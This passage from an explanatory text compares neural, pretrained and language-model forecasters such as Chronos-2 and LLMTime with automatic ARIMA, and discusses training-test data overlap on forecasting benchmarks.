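Smyl's method is the most accurate on all four measures. Its MASE is 3 to 4 per cent lower than ARIMA's, and its sMAPE is 9 per cent lower on monthly series and 4 per cent lower on quarterly series. A difference of 3 or 4 per cent would be undetectable on any of the five classic series.

The two networks fitted to single series do worse than the seasonal naive forecast. This result probably overstates the benefit of training across series, because the networks were simple benchmarks that the M4 organisers supplied, and they seem to have been poor ones. In the 2018 study, feed-forward networks fitted to single series had a slightly lower sMAPE than Naive 2. In M4, the networks' sMAPE on monthly data is 65 per cent higher than Naive 2's. A carelessly fitted network is a weak baseline, just as a carelessly fitted ARIMA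 model is.

The echo state network is a better example of what fitting to one series can achieve. Häußer found no significant difference between its MASE and ARIMA's on either set of series. The network had no seasonal lag, but the seasonal patterns in these series are mostly weak, so there is little reason to expect the same result on accidental deaths.

It also relied on other series, because Häußer chose its general settings, such as the number of hidden values and the strength of the feedback, using a separate set of 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series. He tried 1,320 combinations on each series, which took 4,752,000 fits. The times in the table exclude this search. At the speed of the final runs, the search would have taken about 16 days, whereas ARIMA took 19 minutes for all 3,600 test series, including its own search for a model.

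Häußer also refitted the chosen monthly network with 30 different sets of random weights. Its average MASE over the 2,400 series used for the search ranged only from 0.878 to 0.907. The highest average was mainly due to a failed forecast for one series, whose MASE of 60 added 0.025 to the average. Forecasts for individual series still varied visibly between sets of weights.

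## Pretrained forecasting models and series they may have seen

Smyl's method and N-BEATS were trained on the M4 collection and then used to forecast series from the same collection. Developers train a pretrained forecasting model once, on millions of series from many sources, and users apply it to new series without changing any weights. This approach, called zero-shot forecasting, avoids estimating dozens of weights from 60 or 100 values, and on public benchmarks the best of these models clearly beat automatically selected ARIMA models. But the classic series have been in textbooks and software packages for decades, so the training data may have included the test values.

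### From 60 monthly counts to a forecast

Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe a current example from Amazon with 120 million weights. Suppose an analyst gives it the accidental deaths for 1973–1977 and asks for 1978. The program works as follows:

1. It subtracts the average of the 60 counts (8,786) from each count and divides by their standard deviation (952), so July 1973, with 11,317 deaths, becomes 2.66. It then applies sinh⁻¹(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which barely changes small values and compresses large ones, much as a logarithm does, but also works for negative numbers. July 1973 becomes 1.70.
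2. It cuts the series into patches of 16 values. Since 60 is not a multiple of 16, it adds four zeros at the start, which makes four patches. The first happens to cover exactly 1973, and the last runs from September 1976 to December 1977. A fifth patch, with zeros for values, stands for the future.
3. It attaches two labels to each value, one for its position in time and one for whether it is a real observation. A small network turns the resulting 48 numbers per patch into a vector, which is just a longer list of numbers. With a separator between past and future, the whole series is now six vectors.
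4. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, processes the vectors. Each of its attention layers updates every vector with a weighted sum of information from the others. The network calculates these weights from the vectors themselves, so they differ from series to series.
5. From the future patch, the network produces 21 quantiles for each month. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is a value that the outcome should stay below 90 per cent of the time.
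6. The program reverses the scaling with ŷ = 8,786 + 952 sinh(ẑ). If the median for July 1978 came out as 1.3, the forecast would be 10,403 deaths. The actual count was 10,484.

This network receives no input marking the data as monthly, so it has to infer the yearly cycle from the 60 values, whereas an analyst fitting a seasonal ARIMA model sets the period to 12. The network also forecasts all twelve months at once, so the right comparison is with a seasonal ARIMA model's forecast for the whole year.

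Among other pretrained models, the first version of Chronos turned each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and forecast one token at a time, as a language model does with words. TiRex uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer.

### Real and simulated training data

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss that adds up, over the 21 quantiles,

q × max(z − ẑ, 0) + (1 − q) × max(ẑ − z, 0)

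where z is the actual value after scaling and ẑ is the forecast of quantile q. When q is 0.9, a forecast that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the forecast up to the right level. When q is 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. The median forecast therefore suits MAE and MASE better than MSE.

Ansari and colleagues trained the network on about 50 million series that they made by mixing real ones from 23 public datasets, such as electricity use, taxi trips and Wikipedia page views. The only monthly data among them are the monthly M4 series, and there are no quarterly or yearly data. (Testing Chronos-2 on the M4 series from the previous section would therefore be unfair to ARIMA.)

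They also used 10 million simulated single series and about 12 million groups of related ones. Some simulations combine a trend, a seasonal pattern and noise. Others come from randomly chosen autoregressions or exponential smoothing models, so the network was trained extensively on the kinds of data that linear models describe exactly.

### Results against automatic ARIMA

Two benchmarks now dominate comparisons of these models. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) has 97 tasks, mostly with long histories or long horizons. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, 46 of which include other variables such as prices or weather. Several Amazon researchers built both Chronos-2 and fev-bench. An older collection, Chronos-Bench-II, has 27 tasks with shorter histories, averaging fewer than 300 values.

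The usual summary is the skill score, the percentage by which a model reduces the seasonal naive forecast's error. It uses a geometric mean across tasks, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. The table gives the skill scores that Ansari and colleagues report for MASE, and its last column is calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Chronos-2 | Ensemble of statistical models | Automatic ARIMA | Chronos-2's error compared with ARIMA's |
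| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fev-bench | 35.5% | 15.7% | 11.2% | 27% lower |
| Chronos-Bench-II | 26.5% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 12% lower |
| GIFT-Eval | 30.2% | −52.6% | −7.4% | 35% lower |

These gaps are far larger than the 3 to 9 per cent by which Smyl's method beat ARIMA on M4. Chronos-2 is also faster on fev-bench, where it takes a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series on a graphics processor, while ARIMA takes 19.5 seconds on ordinary processors. These times exclude the training of Chronos-2.

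By September 2026 Chronos-2 no longer led fev-bench. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a general model for tables of data, lists TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 as the top five of 29 methods on that benchmark.

Part of the lead over ARIMA comes from the choice of tasks. Chronos-2 can use the other variables and related series in fev-bench, while the ARIMA models forecast each series from its own past. Without that information, Chronos-2's skill score falls by 4.1 points, but its error is still about 23 per cent below ARIMA's. Shchur and colleagues also limited the statistical models to the last 1,000 values and to seasonal periods of at most 200 steps. A day of five-minute data has 288 steps, so the ARIMA models probably missed the daily cycle in such series. ARIMA also ran out of time on 10 of the 100 tasks in the table, and its scores on those tasks were replaced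 with the seasonal naive scores.

### Short monthly and yearly series

Only 17 of the 100 fev-bench tasks are monthly, quarterly or yearly. Shchur and colleagues recalculated the scores with equal weight for each of six frequency groups, which gave these 17 tasks a third of the total weight. They used a version of MASE that scores quantiles instead of a single forecast. Chronos-2's error was 34 per cent below the statistical ensemble's with the original weights, and still 27 per cent below with the new ones.

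The closest match to the classic monthly series is a test on German consumer prices. Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 product groups, 3 and 12 months ahead, in each year from 2021 to 2025. When Chronos-2 forecast each series separately, it was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing. When it forecast related products together, it was significantly more accurate than both. The significance test probably overstates the certainty, because the same surge in inflation affected most of the products. An analyst with only the airline totals has no related series to add, so the result for separate forecasts is more relevant.

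Their user guide similarly recommends comparing Chronos-2 with statistical methods when monthly or less frequent data have short histories. It warns that accuracy falls when a series has fewer than about ten observations.

### Language models and the airline data

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) tested pretrained language models that had no special training in forecasting. Its method, LLMTime, rescales the values, writes them as digits separated by commas, and has the model continue the text about 20 times. It then takes the median for each period. The test data included two of the classic series, airline passengers and sunspots (705 values, not the yearly series), which come with the Python forecasting package Darts.

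Over the eight Darts series together, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 gave better probability forecasts than ARIMA and several neural networks. On the airline data, LLMTime continued both the trend and the seasonal pattern. But the ARIMA models were not ideal, as Gruver and colleagues chose among models with 12, 20 or 30 lags and list no seasonal terms. These lags include the value from a year earlier, but the model has to estimate 12 or more weights from about 115 months of data.

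GPT-3 may also have had the answers in its training data, which came from text on the internet. Gruver and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it was reciting them:

- The training text is unlikely to contain the numbers in LLMTime's unusual format.
- Language models mostly memorise text that they encounter many times, and time series data are probably not repeated often enough.
- GPT-3 also did well on three series from after its training data ended in September 2021: traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC, and electricity in Turkey. On the last 30 values of each, it matched or beat the other methods.

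The first reason is fairly strong, because rescaling changes the digits. The second is weak for the airline data, which Box and Jenkins printed in their textbook and many tutorials repeat. The third shows that GPT-3 can forecast without having memorised the answers, but not that it did so for the airline series. A more direct check would be to give the model the published monthly totals for 1949–1959 and ask for those for 1960, since matching all twelve exactly would prove memorisation.

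Recent series stop being a safe test as newer models are trained. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) uses the same Darts series and three later ones. By then the three later series had been public for about two years, so they are a safe test only for language models whose training data ended before 2023.

### Overlap between training and test data

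Models built specifically for forecasting have a similar problem. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets behind 22 pretrained models. Of the 401 datasets, only 6 per cent were not in any model's training data. One dataset on Australian electricity demand, for example, was used to train two of the models and test two others.

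Such overlaps are easy to miss because researchers rename, rescale and recombine datasets. One electricity dataset has three names, and another is a subset of a larger dataset with its values divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues cite documented cases in which an overlap improved test scores by more than 50 per cent.

They also describe a less direct kind of leakage. A model trained on German share prices through early 2020 has learned the shape of the Covid crash, which helps it forecast American share prices for the same months.

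Each yearly sunspot value is the average of that year's monthly values, so a model trained on monthly sunspots has in effect been trained on the yearly test values too. The fev-bench rules do not count the same data at a different frequency as leakage, so developers could truthfully report no overlap.

### How much does it help to have seen a series?

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the benefit on daily rainfall. They compared 299 stretches of rain-gauge data from the training files of the original Chronos models with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that the files did not include. They scored the forecasts by the models' own training loss rather than MASE, which was useless here because about 73 per cent of days were dry and the median forecast was nearly always zero.

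The Chronos models did slightly worse on the gauges from their training data than on other gauges. Five models without those gauges in their listed training data also did worse on them, so the gauges are harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues concluded that any advantage from training on a gauge was below about 5 to 6 per cent of the loss.

They then added copies of rainfall series to a training set and counted how many repetitions a model needed before it forecast those series noticeably better. Most models needed between 8 and 80, but Moirai showed no effect even after 320. Chronos's original training would have included each day of the rain-gauge data only about once.

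This is reassuring for obscure data, but less so for the airline series, which could be in a training set many times under different names. It is also weak evidence about language models. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which including a test set just once in a language model's training data measurably improved the model's score. They also cite evidence that Moirai's scores got worse when the model was retrained without its developers' benchmark data.

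### The developers' reply

Developers have three main defences, the first of which is to keep test data out of training. *GIFT-Eval* comes with a separate training collection that its creators checked for overlap. The developers of TiRex and Toto left out a solar power dataset because they could not rule out overlap.

The second is disclosure. Developers who submit a model to fev-bench must report which tasks overlap with its training data, and Shchur and colleagues replace its scores on those tasks with scores from an older model, Chronos-Bolt. The reported overlap was zero for Chronos-2, 10 per cent of tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and 28 per cent for Moirai-2.0. The ranking did not change when Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks that overlapped with any other model's training data. They call self-reporting "the only practical option available to any public benchmark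 today", but it depends on developers knowing exactly what is in their data.

The third and strongest defence is synthetic training data. Ansari and colleagues trained versions of Chronos-2 on real data only and on synthetic data only. The table shows each version's MASE skill scores after the first stage of training, without the later stage on longer histories.

| Training data | fev-bench | Chronos-Bench-II | GIFT-Eval |
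| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real and synthetic | 35.2% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Synthetic only | 32.9% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| Real only | 28.9% | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| Automatic ARIMA, for comparison | 11.2% | 16.0% | −7.4% |

A network that has trained only on simulated series can't have memorised any real ones, yet this version keeps most of the lead over ARIMA. Memorisation therefore can't be the main reason for that lead. (The developers may still have chosen the network's design partly by its benchmark scores, which is a milder form of the problem with reused test sets.)

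### What a clean test would need

The safest test data are values recorded after training ended, or unpublished series. Organisers of forecasting competitions often keep the test values secret, and some benchmarks collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. Shchur and colleagues object that secret data make it hard for developers to see where a model fails, and that waiting for outcomes takes months.

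It would take much longer for the classic series. The airline, deaths, lynx and Nile data all end before 1980. The yearly sunspot record is still growing, but by only one value a year, so even a test as short as the one on airline passengers would take twelve years.

New data can also be easier or harder to forecast than old data, regardless of leakage. When Yang and colleagues tested a Chronos model on rainfall since June 2024, its loss was about 8 per cent lower than on older rainfall from the same pool of stations, although its training files included neither. Comparing a model's scores on new and old data is therefore a poor way to measure leakage. Running ARIMA on the same new data avoids this problem, because both methods are then tested under the same conditions.

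A model trained only on synthetic data could be tested on the classic series without leakage, since none of their values could have entered its training. The tests, such as forecasting the 1978 deaths or the 1921–1934 lynx counts, would still be short.
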